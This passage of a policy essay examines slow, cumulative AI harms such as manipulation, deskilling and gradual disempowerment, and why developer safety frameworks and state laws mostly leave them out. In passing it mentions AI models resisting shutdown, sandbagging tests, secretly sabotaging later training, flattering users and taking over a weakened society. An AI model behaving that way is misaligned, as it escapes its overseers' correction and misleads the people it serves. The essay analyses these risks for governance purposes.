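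OpenAI's usage rules and investigations mainly target people who misuse its products, so they are unlikely to catch a harm that comes from ordinary use. Its Frontier Governance Framework has more authority. In it, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, so in principle manipulation could stop a release. But without defined levels for manipulation, the commitment has the same vagueness that the developers cite as a reason for keeping such harms out of their stricter frameworks.

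Stein-Perlman doubts that even the Preparedness Framework constrains OpenAI much. He expects the company to do whatever its leaders want, and does not think its safety committees or board would successfully object. The pauses over Astra are some evidence against him, although the leaders may have wanted them anyway. If he is right, leaving slow harms out of the framework matters less than the critics suppose, because the framework protects less than it appears to.

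## What the criteria, company frameworks and laws leave out

OpenAI sets a capability threshold for a danger only if the danger meets five criteria. The last is about timing, and a slow harm could meet that one and still fail another. The judgements in this table are rough and are not OpenAI's own.

| | Manipulation | Erosion of shared knowledge | Deskilling | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
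| **Plausible** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though disputed |
| **Measurable** | Partly: testers can measure persuasive skill, but not its effect on a country | No known test | Hardly: the loss happens in the user | Partly: testers can measure which jobs a model can do, but not who holds influence |
| **Severe** | Only if it leads to something like a war or an economic crisis | Only indirectly, for example if people ignore warnings in an epidemic | Possibly, if mistakes by less skilled doctors or engineers add up | Unclear: the economy might grow throughout |
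| **Net new** | Yes, at such low cost | Doubtful: it has older causes | Partly | Yes |
| **Instantaneous or irremediable** | If people no longer want to correct it | If nobody can rebuild the institutions | If nobody is left to teach the skill | If people lose the power to reverse it |

### Where slow harms fail

No harm fails outright in the bottom row, since each could become irremediable under some condition.

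OpenAI's wording can also cover more slow-building harms than it first appears to. People must feel the severe harms immediately "once realized", so the delay is measured from the outcome rather than from its cause. Suppose that over twenty years a country's radiologists lose the ability to read scans unaided, and then the software fails everywhere. The harm is sudden if the outcome is the software failure, because patients suffer at once. If the outcome is instead the loss of skill, the harm is gradual and retraining might repair it. OpenAI does not explain how to choose between these descriptions.

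The second half of the criterion is stricter. A harm counts as irremediable only if it is "inevitable" because no feasible remedy exists, so a loss that a country could half repair at great expense would probably not qualify.

OpenAI did not apply this strictly to AI self-improvement, which it tracks as a "potentially irremediable" risk. It worries that rapid progress would leave its oversight unable to identify and reduce new dangers, including the loss of human control over the system. Nobody has died at that point, but OpenAI infers that severe harm may follow because people have lost the means to prevent it. Those who fear gradual disempowerment reason in much the same way. OpenAI could reply that its staff can track self-improvement because it would happen inside the company's own offices. That is a real difference in how easily the two risks can be measured, but not in how quickly they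 cause harm.

The severity requirement is probably the bigger obstacle to covering manipulation and gradual disempowerment. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. It sets no time limit, so thousands of deaths spread over a decade would qualify. But a manipulated election may kill nobody, and people could lose influence over the economy even if it grew every year. Someone who regards these as catastrophes has to show that they would eventually cause deaths or economic damage, or persuade OpenAI to change its definition.

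The requirement that a harm be "net new" is less of a barrier. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 helps the critics, because a fixed baseline doesn't absorb each new model's small contribution. But slow harms tend to have several causes, some older than chatbots. Local newspapers, for example, were closing long before 2021. If a town could have lost its shared account of events without AI, that outcome is not strictly new, although OpenAI also counts outcomes that existing tools could not produce at the same scale or cost.

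For shared knowledge and deskilling, the main problem is that OpenAI needs a test of the model's abilities that closely tracks the harm, and there is no obvious one. The lack of a test doesn't explain why both harms are missing from OpenAI's Research Categories, which exist partly for abilities the company cannot yet measure rigorously. Besides nuclear and radiological weapons, those categories cover a model acting alone over long periods, copying itself and resisting shutdown, undermining safeguards, and "sandbagging", which means performing differently in tests than in real use.

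The timing criterion therefore matters less than the dispute suggests. Even without it, OpenAI would have grounds to exclude all four harms, unless it also widened its definition of severity or found better tests.

### What Google and Anthropic cover

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (2026), has no timing criterion. Google identifies the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets a threshold at the minimum ability each path requires. It added a threshold for manipulation in version 3.0, in September 2025, and kept it in version 3.1, but still calls it exploratory.

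Google has also run experiments on manipulation. It uses "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to each threshold. If a model reaches one, Google must write a safety case, an argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal body must accept this argument before Google can make the model generally available.

Google does consider the speed of harm when it decides how strongly to protect a model's weights from theft. It argues that the "lower velocity" of harm from manipulation, together with society's defences, counts against security measures that would substantially slow innovation. But it recommends the same level of security for manipulation as for weapons and cyberattacks, and reserves higher levels for models that speed up or automate AI research.

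Google's manipulation threshold concerns misuse, so it might not cover a slight political lean that came from a model's training data. Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set these for weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation, though it may add others later. A model with a modest manipulative effect on each of many users could therefore stay below Google's only threshold for manipulation.

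Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, defines catastrophic risk by size, with no requirement about timing. Its examples are threats to human existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A slow harm could fit that description, but none has a threshold of its own. The four thresholds cover:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
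- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
- misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals their developers did not intend, in high-stakes settings;
- automating research in fields such as AI, energy and weapons.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems covers sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly more likely. For example, a model used inside an AI company might secretly influence how the company trains later models. Years could pass before anyone was hurt, so the threshold evidently allows for a long delay between cause and catastrophe. But it is still meant for deliberate or accidental sabotage by an AI system, rather than many small effects of ordinary use.

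The threshold for automated research comes closest to covering gradual disempowerment. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Google has a similar threshold for replacing any of its teams that work on improving AI. These definitions suggest that a company can specify what it would mean for AI to replace people, at least in its own workplace. But Anthropic is mainly concerned with speed, including rapid disruption of the global balance of power, and neither company sets a threshold for replacing civil servants, journalists or most other workers.

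Anthropic's thresholds also omit manipulation. The company leaves concerns outside the policy to its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society. However, its Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025, covers manipulation and cyberattacks and describes a tiered system for assessing models.

Anthropic and OpenAI each left manipulation out of the policy they wrote for themselves but included it in the one they wrote for regulators. The most likely reason is European rules, because OpenAI's document for regulators is also its public summary under the EU's code for AI developers, and that code mentions manipulation.

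### Europe's broader test

The code is voluntary, but a company that follows it has a recognised way to meet its obligations under the EU's AI Act. The relevant part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most capable models. The independent experts who led the drafting expected only about five to fifteen companies to fall under it. Companies that sign must assess four "systemic risks" whatever their speed: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. (The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, uses the same term differently.)

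Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks. Under the Code, a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the European market, and be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that use the model. Six further characteristics contribute to the judgement, but a risk need not have all of them.

| Contributing characteristic | What it means | Would a slow harm have it? |
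|---|---|---|
| **Capability-dependent** | The risk grows with the model's abilities, or appears only in the most advanced models | Manipulation might; deskilling need not |
| **Reach-dependent** | It grows as the model reaches more people | Usually |
| **High velocity** | It can arrive faster than anyone can respond | No |
| **Compounding or cascading** | It can set off other risks | Often |
| **Difficult or impossible to reverse** | Repair would take extraordinary effort, money or time, or is impossible | Possibly |
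| **Asymmetric impact** | A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm | Influence campaigns would; deskilling would not |

Under the Code, speed counts towards including a risk, but slow risks can still be included. The Code also defines irreversibility more broadly than OpenAI does, since it covers losses that people could repair only with extraordinary effort.

Slow harms may not meet the essential characteristics as easily. A student can lose the habit of writing by using a cheap, two-year-old model, in which case the harm is not specific to the most advanced models. The same objection applies when a newspaper loses its readers to automatic summaries. The Code lists public mental health, democratic processes, freedom of information and the concentration of power as examples for companies to draw on, but each company makes the initial judgement about whether a risk from its model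 is systemic.

The company has much less discretion over manipulation. It must test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and monitor the model after release. It must also define measurable tiers based on the model's abilities, including at least one the model has not reached. The Code lets companies use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four named risks.

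OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework appears to fall short of this, since it has three tiers for each of the other named risks but none for manipulation. The full version that signatories must give to the EU's AI Office may contain more than the public summary. If it also has no tiers for manipulation, OpenAI is treating a condition that the European Commission set for following the Code as optional.

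The Code's definition of manipulation covers the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, particularly through long exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. This fits a covert campaign better than an unintended bias. Testing is also more likely to catch effects that appear quickly, because the Code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

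Other provisions suit slow harms better. Companies should consider how fast people are adopting their models, and can interview members of the public about the effects. The Code also endorses precaution where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. These provisions give a regulator some basis for asking about deskilling, but they don't require a company to set a threshold for it.

### The single-incident rule in American law

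California's definition of catastrophe is much narrower. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escapes the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

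The law's threshold of 50 deaths is far below OpenAI's, but slow harms still have almost no chance of qualifying. If doctors who had come to rely on AI missed sixty fatal cancers, in different hospitals, over five years, the total would exceed 50. But the deaths would not come from a single incident, and the model would have done none of the three things the law lists. A manipulated election would be excluded for similar reasons, and also because the law counts deaths, injuries and property damage rather than damage to democracy.

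An earlier version of California's bill used the broader phrase "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A long influence campaign might have counted as a scheme, but the harm would still have had to involve a dangerous capability and reach a numerical threshold, then 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final law doesn't define "incident", so a court could in principle read it broadly, but the deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct" makes that reading harder to argue for.

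The law's annual review is unlikely to change the definition of catastrophic risk. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this requirement doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

The bill amending New York's RAISE Act, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same figures and also requires a single incident involving particular conduct by the model. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its thresholds for computing power and revenue match California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary.

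Both definitions set a minimum, and companies can go beyond it. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says that systemic risk includes harm from a single incident of this size, so the term can also cover other kinds of harm. But a company that did only what the two states require could ignore all four slow harms.

### Tests without thresholds

Some testing happens outside these rules. Companies usually release a new model with a system card, a document that reports the model's abilities, limitations and safety results. California law allows developers to put the summaries it requires in the system card, but it requires them only for catastrophic risks, so it lets companies choose whether their system cards report anything on manipulation or on users' attachment to a chatbot.

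In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to the baseline safety tests for its new models. Such a test can show whether a model encourages a lonely user to depend on it, and the company can correct the model's replies before release. But the test cannot predict how many people will have withdrawn from their friends after a year of use. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks sets a level of emotional reliance at which the company would have to withhold a model.

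Anthropic studies the emotional impacts of AI, its use in education, and political even-handedness. Research on even-handedness could detect a slight political lean that rules on misuse would miss. The company's Economic Index uses millions of conversations to track how people use its models across the economy. The index might show that people are handing more of a certain kind of work to AI, but not whether they can still do that work themselves.

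Emotional dependence joins the four slow harms in the table below because it now has a test of its own.

| Slow harm | Pre-release test | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Manipulation** | Yes: the EU Code requires one, and Google tests models against its own threshold | Google has an exploratory one; Anthropic describes tiers; OpenAI has published none |
| **Emotional dependence** | In part: OpenAI's baseline tests cover the model, not its effect on users over time | None |
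| **Erosion of shared knowledge** | None specifically required, though the EU Code tells companies to consider democratic processes and freedom of information | None |
| **Deskilling** | None required | None |
| **Gradual disempowerment** | Only for the automation of research, mainly in AI | Only for the automation of research, mainly in AI |

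## How small harms could add up to a permanent loss

Leaving slow harms out of laws and company frameworks would matter much less if people could always repair them later. Researchers have proposed three reasons why people might not be able to. One is that accumulated damage leaves society too fragile to survive a shock. Another is that institutions that no longer need people stop serving them. The third is that slow harms make some other catastrophe more likely or harder to survive.

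### Fragility and collapse

An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Most writing on how AI could cause one describes a sudden event. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent system seizes the world's resources to make paperclips. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the sudden kind the "decisive" hypothesis and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, in which many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much.

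She sets her illustration in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and corporate resistance to the necessary taxes has kept a universal basic income from working. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. The already unstable markets crash, and people riot. After years of fabricated news, they are too divided to help restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications networks also start to fail. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

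The scenario is less gradual than the hypothesis it illustrates. Kasirzadeh thinks a modest disturbance could bring down a society that is fragile enough, but the attack in her scenario hits power grids on three continents at once, which is the kind of sudden disaster that developers already test for. The slow harms matter in her story because they determine whether the world recovers. A company that stopped the attack would prevent this collapse but leave society just as fragile.

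Her more general argument comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. It has four steps:

1. AI causes small disturbances in several places, such as employment, news and digital security.
2. The disturbances spread through the connections between institutions, as one failed power station can overload others.
3. They amplify one another. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
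4. Beyond a critical threshold, one more small disturbance abruptly changes how the whole system works.

In the decisive hypothesis, a single superintelligence can reach every part of society and nothing constrains it. In the accumulative hypothesis, each AI system affects only some parts, and society gradually loses its ability to correct itself. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and her graph of accumulating disruption rises in a zigzag.

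### Institutions that stop needing people

A permanent loss may not require a collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also cannot function without human work and thought, which creates an incentive to look after people. This second influence is easy to overlook because it has been present in every society.

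Most people earn their money by working, and businesses produce what people with money will buy. If AI does the work instead, most people lose their main source of income and much of their influence over what the economy produces. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Companies and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which speeds up the replacement.

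Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. This evidence is helpful but limited, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions can therefore survive the loss of some of the dependence on citizens that may have produced them. But Norway still relies on its people for most of its work.

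Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could produce and spread ideas among themselves, so a belief that harms humans might persist despite the damage.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

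Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy state would restrain a harmful economy, or that voters would restrain a harmful state, because power gained in one domain can do damage in another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence legislation and public attitudes. A company that has replaced its staff with AI could similarly fund politicians who oppose limits on automation, then use the looser rules to automate more and earn more.

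Fixing a problem in one domain can also weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it prevents poverty, but citizens now depend on the government for their living while the government no longer depends on them for revenue. If it then regulates AI-generated media to protect culture, it gains power over what its voters see. Meanwhile, competition among firms and among states keeps pushing them to hand over more work to AI in every domain, even if nobody intends the result and no AI system seeks power.

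Other writers describe further ways people could lose the ability to turn back. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), infrastructure and markets may eventually depend on AI so heavily that removing it would risk their collapse. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) emphasises deskilling, in which people who delegate decisions to AI lose the ability to make them and then cannot contest the results. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in everyday AI use, suggests that teams of humans and AI assistants may first outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well.

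### Slow harms as risk factors

A slow harm can also matter without causing a permanent loss itself, if it makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to survive. The philosopher Toby Ord calls anything that does this a "risk factor." *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gives the example of a war between great powers. Humanity could survive such a war, but the war might push the countries involved to develop or use far more dangerous weapons.

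Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply the idea to AI as it was in 2022, including the systems that choose what people see on social media. If these systems polarise voters, legislators may become less willing to compromise and fail to pass laws against serious dangers. In a pandemic, people who have read conspiracy theories may refuse to wear masks or be vaccinated. They also describe how rivalry over AI could lead to nuclear war, and how disinformation could cause climate policy to fail. They do not estimate the size of these effects and say little about AI's benefits.

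A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a risk factor could matter. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 10% chance of happening in a given decade, and society has a 1% chance of never recovering from one. The risk of a permanent collapse in that decade is then 0.1%. If distrust of public health advice raises the chance of never recovering to 3%, the overall risk triples to 0.3%, even though distrust alone would not cause a collapse.

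*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how several slow harms could worsen one another. In a polycrisis, harms together do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales thinks this could happen because some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with the rest. Constant cyberattacks would use up money and staff, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rising inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities would have less reason to address these harms, and disinformation would make it harder for everyone to agree on what was wrong.

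Bales describes three ways this could end in a lasting catastrophe. A few people or states might gain extreme power and keep it. AI systems might come to make society's central decisions, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Or a power-seeking AI system might take over a society too disorganised to stop it. Takeover fits Ord's idea best, because it is a separate catastrophe that the slow harms make easier. Bales also mentions that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war. The paper imagines how things could fail, as NASA does when planning a space mission, and deliberately sets aside most of AI's benefits. It therefore gives a reason to investigate these dangers but does not estimate how likely they are.

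### What makes the loss permanent

| | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment | Risk factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What builds up** | Fragility across connected institutions | Institutions' independence from people | The chance of another catastrophe, or of not recovering from it |
| **Why the loss is permanent** | A shock causes a collapse that nobody can repair | People lose the means of regaining their influence | The other catastrophe is permanent |
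| **Does it need a sudden event?** | Yes, though perhaps a small one | No | Usually |
| **Must the slow harm have a point of no return?** | Yes | Yes | No |

Mowshowitz worried that a persuasive AI system could stop people from wanting to correct the harm it does. Gradual disempowerment is a similar worry, but Kulveit and colleagues also describe people who want a correction and cannot get it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having little influence from having lost it permanently. The loss is permanent only if no realistic means of restoring that influence remains, so evidence that people are losing influence would not be enough to confirm the theory of gradual disempowerment.

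The risk-factor view does not depend on the critics' premise that some slow harms become irreversible. A country might be able to repair its polarised politics at any time, but if a pandemic arrived before it did, the polarisation would lead to more deaths. To assess such a harm, a developer would have to ask what else it makes more likely, and this can hardly be learned by testing one model's abilities.

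### A small model of accumulation

A simple equation shows how timing could matter. Suppose that in each period, perhaps a year, society adds an amount *a* of some slow harm and repairs a fraction *d* of the harm that already exists:

harm next period = (1 − *d*) × harm now + *a*

The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any real harm. Let *a* be 3 and *d* be 0.1, and let harm start at 0. Harm is 3 after one period and 5.7 after two, which is 90% of 3 plus another 3. It grows more slowly as it gets larger, because society repairs a tenth of a larger total. At 30, society would repair as much harm as it added, so harm approaches 30 and levels off. In general, it approaches *a* divided by *d*.

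Now suppose the point of no return is 24. Harm passes it in period 16, rising from 23.8 to 24.4, a smaller increase than in any earlier period. People couldn't tell from the harm itself that it had passed this point, but their ability to repair it drops, with *d* falling from 0.1 to 0.01.

| Action | *d* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None before the crossing | 0.1 | Harm heads for 30 and passes 24 in period 16 |
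| Halve *a* in period 10 | 0.1 | Harm falls from 19.5 towards 15 |
| Halve *a* after the crossing | 0.01 | Harm keeps rising, towards 150 |

The same cut that works in period 10 fails after period 16. Just keeping harm at 24.4 after the crossing would require cutting *a* by more than 90%. Even if society stopped adding harm, it would need 69 periods to repair half of what had built up, compared with seven before the crossing. People could still recover, but too slowly to help anyone alive at the time. Recovery would be impossible only if *d* fell to zero.

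Suppose someone monitors the harm and sets a warning at 20. The warning first sounds in period 11, five periods before the crossing. If researchers take two periods to confirm the finding and legislators take three to pass a law, the law comes too late. A warning set at 15 would sound in period 7, nine periods before the crossing, but it would also sound for a harm that was going to level off safely at 18.

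Small changes to the model can represent the three theories. Kasirzadeh's triggering event would be a large one-off addition to harm. A shock of 4 would raise harm to only about 12 in period 3, but would push it past 24 in period 11. Under gradual disempowerment, *d* would shrink as people lost influence, so society's ability to repair the harm would weaken well before period 16. On the risk-factor view, harm is dangerous even if it never reaches 24, because a pandemic does more damage whenever harm is high.

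### Has anyone found a threshold?

The model assumes that a point of no return exists. Kasirzadeh does not say where her critical threshold lies, and she leaves open what the early signs of approaching it would be. Kulveit and colleagues list finding the tipping points among their research priorities. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats that priority and adds that researchers still need a formal framework defining gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. Without a threshold, harm in the model levels off at 30, and people can reduce it whenever they choose.

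Kasirzadeh supports her case with examples from other fields, such as tipping points in the climate and failures that spread through power grids. These show that gradual pressure can cause abrupt change in some systems, but they don't show that AI puts society under that kind of pressure. She also answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, arguing that the modern world is much more closely connected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread worldwide, since it affected economies almost everywhere. But it is poor evidence that such disruption lasts, because most of those economies recovered.

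Some social losses clearly become irreversible at some point, as when the last speaker of an unwritten language dies. A skill could disappear in the same way. It is much less clear that a country's shared knowledge or its people's political influence would disappear so completely, because citizens can found newspapers and overthrow governments.

### Adaptation and resistance

People may also get better at repairing a harm as it grows. In the model, a modest rise in *d*, from 0.1 to 0.13, is enough to make harm level off at about 23, so it never reaches 24.

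In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group consider only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe societies sliding towards disaster with little opposition, but people have often opposed new technology. English textile workers destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so a loss of influence in one need not become global.

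This is a fair criticism of the theories' emphasis, but they do cover resistance. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence government and public opinion. They also expect AI to help states predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička thinks they treat open conflict too briefly, but concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power. Societies have escaped earlier traps, but this doesn't guarantee that they will again, because only the societies that survived are around to draw that lesson.

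The disagreement depends largely on whether resistance would still work when people needed it. A strike puts pressure on an employer only if it needs the strikers, and soldiers can protect a crowd by refusing to shoot only if the army consists of people. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI gradually removes the need for workers and human soldiers, so people would have to resist while their labour was still valuable. Jedlička's examples suggest that some will. But the machine-breakers did not stop mechanisation for long, so opposition alone does not show that *d* will rise.

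### Could AI help people keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay responding to Kulveit and colleagues, makes a different objection. It argues that if developers build aligned AI, meaning systems that reliably act in people's interests, people would still own the companies and the computers, so they would receive income even if nobody earned a wage. They could use AI to invest that income, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. Truthful advisers would warn leaders if they were about to lose control. Since only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, they should be able to coordinate.

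On this view, handing decisions to AI is not a loss in itself, because an aligned system might carry out people's wishes better than they could. The essay estimates that, if the technical problem of alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is roughly a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It recommends leaving much of the work until later, because people will understand a gradual problem better once it has begun and will have more capable AI to help them.

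The argument about ownership is fairly convincing for people who own a lot, but most people own little. The essay accepts that citizens without valuable labour could lose their influence to a few investors, executives and officials. Everyone else would still be disempowered, perhaps just as permanently.

Formal control may also give people less power than it seems to. Britain collects taxes in the King's name, but he does not set the rates. An AI system could faithfully serve a ministry or a company without serving the public, or even the minister. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions could drift away from human interests even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly. The comparison with the monarchy is imperfect, however, because British monarchs did not lose their powers unnoticed, since Parliament fought a civil war over them.

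The essay also develops the best version of the theory it criticises, and describes it as more convincing than expected. In this version, about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers who want quick advantages over one another. Customers come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term dangers, so companies invest less in truthfulness. People who insist on truthful AI use it more cautiously and fall behind. Aligned AI might be technically possible, but too few people would choose it.

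The advice to wait looks riskier in the model, where a society that waits for the warning at 20 has only five periods left. Better AI would help only if it shortened the response or raised *d*. Even if AI systems can research and draft a policy within days, the slowest step may be persuading those who profit from the harm to accept the policy.

### What would count against these theories?

Almost any event could seem to confirm predictions that small harms will add up to a permanent loss. An economic crash could be taken as evidence that society was fragile, and a boom as evidence that prosperity is hiding people's loss of influence. In the model, harm follows the same path for the first 15 periods whether the point of no return is 24, 29 or absent. Early observations could therefore support a claim that harm is accumulating, but not that it will become permanent.

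Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her hypothesis is too complex to be useful for prediction. She replies that society is complex, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations. That is a good research plan, but it leaves open which results would lead her to give up the hypothesis.

Kulveit and colleagues come closer by proposing things to measure, including AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much widely read or watched material humans still create. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can understand the laws. Most of these measures track how much AI is doing, which few people dispute will grow. A stronger test would compare them with evidence of how well institutions respond to people, such as whether governments still change policy when voters object. If AI took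 over most of the work in a country and its government remained as responsive as before, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

Jedlička's alternative is no easier to refute. It says the future may branch, reverse or erupt into conflict, so nearly any outcome would fit it, and Jedlička acknowledges that the framework is not a complete predictive model. The risk-factor view is the easiest of these ideas to test in part, because researchers can compare how societies with more and less trust handled the same pandemic. This could show whether distrust made the response worse, but not how much of the distrust came from AI.

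## When each model release adds only a little

Developers test one model at a time, so a harm that builds up over many releases may never show as a large change in any single test. Each version of a chatbot might flatter users slightly more than the last, for example. Philosophers and economists studied choices like this long before AI companies faced them, and they disagree about why it would be wrong to add a harm too small for anyone to detect.

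### Harms nobody can feel

Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells an example that the philosopher Jonathan Glover published in 1975. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they return with some moral qualms. Every lunch consists of 100 baked beans, so this time each bandit takes one bean from each plate. The pleasure of one bean is below the "discrimination threshold", the smallest difference a person can notice, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, even though the villagers go as hungry as before.

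Glover thought such harms should count as fractions rather than zero. *Making No Difference* (Pomona College, 2021) explains that under his Principle of Divisibility, each bandit has taken 100 beans and so has done the harm of stealing one lunch. Glover contrasted the beans with elections, which have an absolute threshold because further votes change nothing once a candidate has a majority.

Derek Parfit devised a harsher case for his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the New Statesman's account, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. Each torturer used to turn one victim's dial a thousand steps. Now each presses a button that turns every victim's dial one step. No victim can feel a single step, but by the end of the day they are all in agony.

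In Warren Quinn's 1990 thought experiment, the self-torturer wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can choose to move up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never move back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so taking the money seems sensible every time. Eventually he is in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0.

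The economist Alfred Kahn described a similar pattern in markets in 1966 and called it "the tyranny of small decisions". His example was the railway to Ithaca, New York, the only reliable way to get there in bad weather. People drove or flew when the weather was good, so the railway lost money and stopped carrying passengers. Each decision to drive or fly was reasonable, but nobody had asked the travellers whether they wanted to lose the railway.

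A company that releases one model after another resembles the self-torturer, except that other people feel most of the pain. Several companies adding to the same harm are more like Parfit's torturers. Residents who each ask an AI system about a council vote instead of buying the local newspaper resemble Kahn's travellers.

### Judging acts as a set

In 1984 Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. He imagined two men shooting him at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Together the men shortened his life, though neither did so individually. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, stresses that each shot belongs to the set because of its causal connection with the death, not merely because the shooter took part.

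On this view, a regulator could hold a company responsible for the combined effect of twenty releases without showing that any one of them did noticeable damage.

Parfit later changed his mind, and in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he decided that the effects of single acts were always enough to explain what was wrong. One difficulty with assessing people's acts together was deciding who belongs to the group. Suppose many people each pour a pint of water into a cart that will carry it to wounded men in the desert. Someone who adds a pint when the cart is already full only makes it overflow. To exclude that person from the group that helped, we have to ask what the single pint did.

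Parfit also imagined a torturer's nephew who visits on a holiday and may press the button once. The machines are already half-primed. The uncle says lightning caused this, but other torturers might have done it. The nephew would be acting alone if it was lightning and as part of a group if it was other torturers. The victims would suffer the same either way, so Parfit thought the objection to pressing the button was the same too.

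Parfit believed that pain could get worse by amounts too small to notice, and that these amounts added up. To make such harms easier to take seriously, he suggested imagining the same total concentrated on one person. For example, a company could easily dismiss a chatbot change that wastes one minute a week for each user, but across ten million users this adds up to about 19 years of human time every week.

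### The expected-value reply

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tried to show that people can have good reason to avoid such acts without appealing to groups. He imagined a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases don't trigger an order, but one in 25 does, and the farm then raises and kills 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know which purchase that will be has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer. The expected harm is therefore one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered a replacement after every sale.

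The same calculation works for AI. Suppose one of 50 releases will trigger a loss of 1,000 units, and nobody knows which. Each release then carries an expected loss of 1,000 ÷ 50, or 20 units. A release with benefits worth only 15 units is a bad bet, even though 49 of the 50 are harmless. The loss might occur because one more release pushes society past a point of no return.

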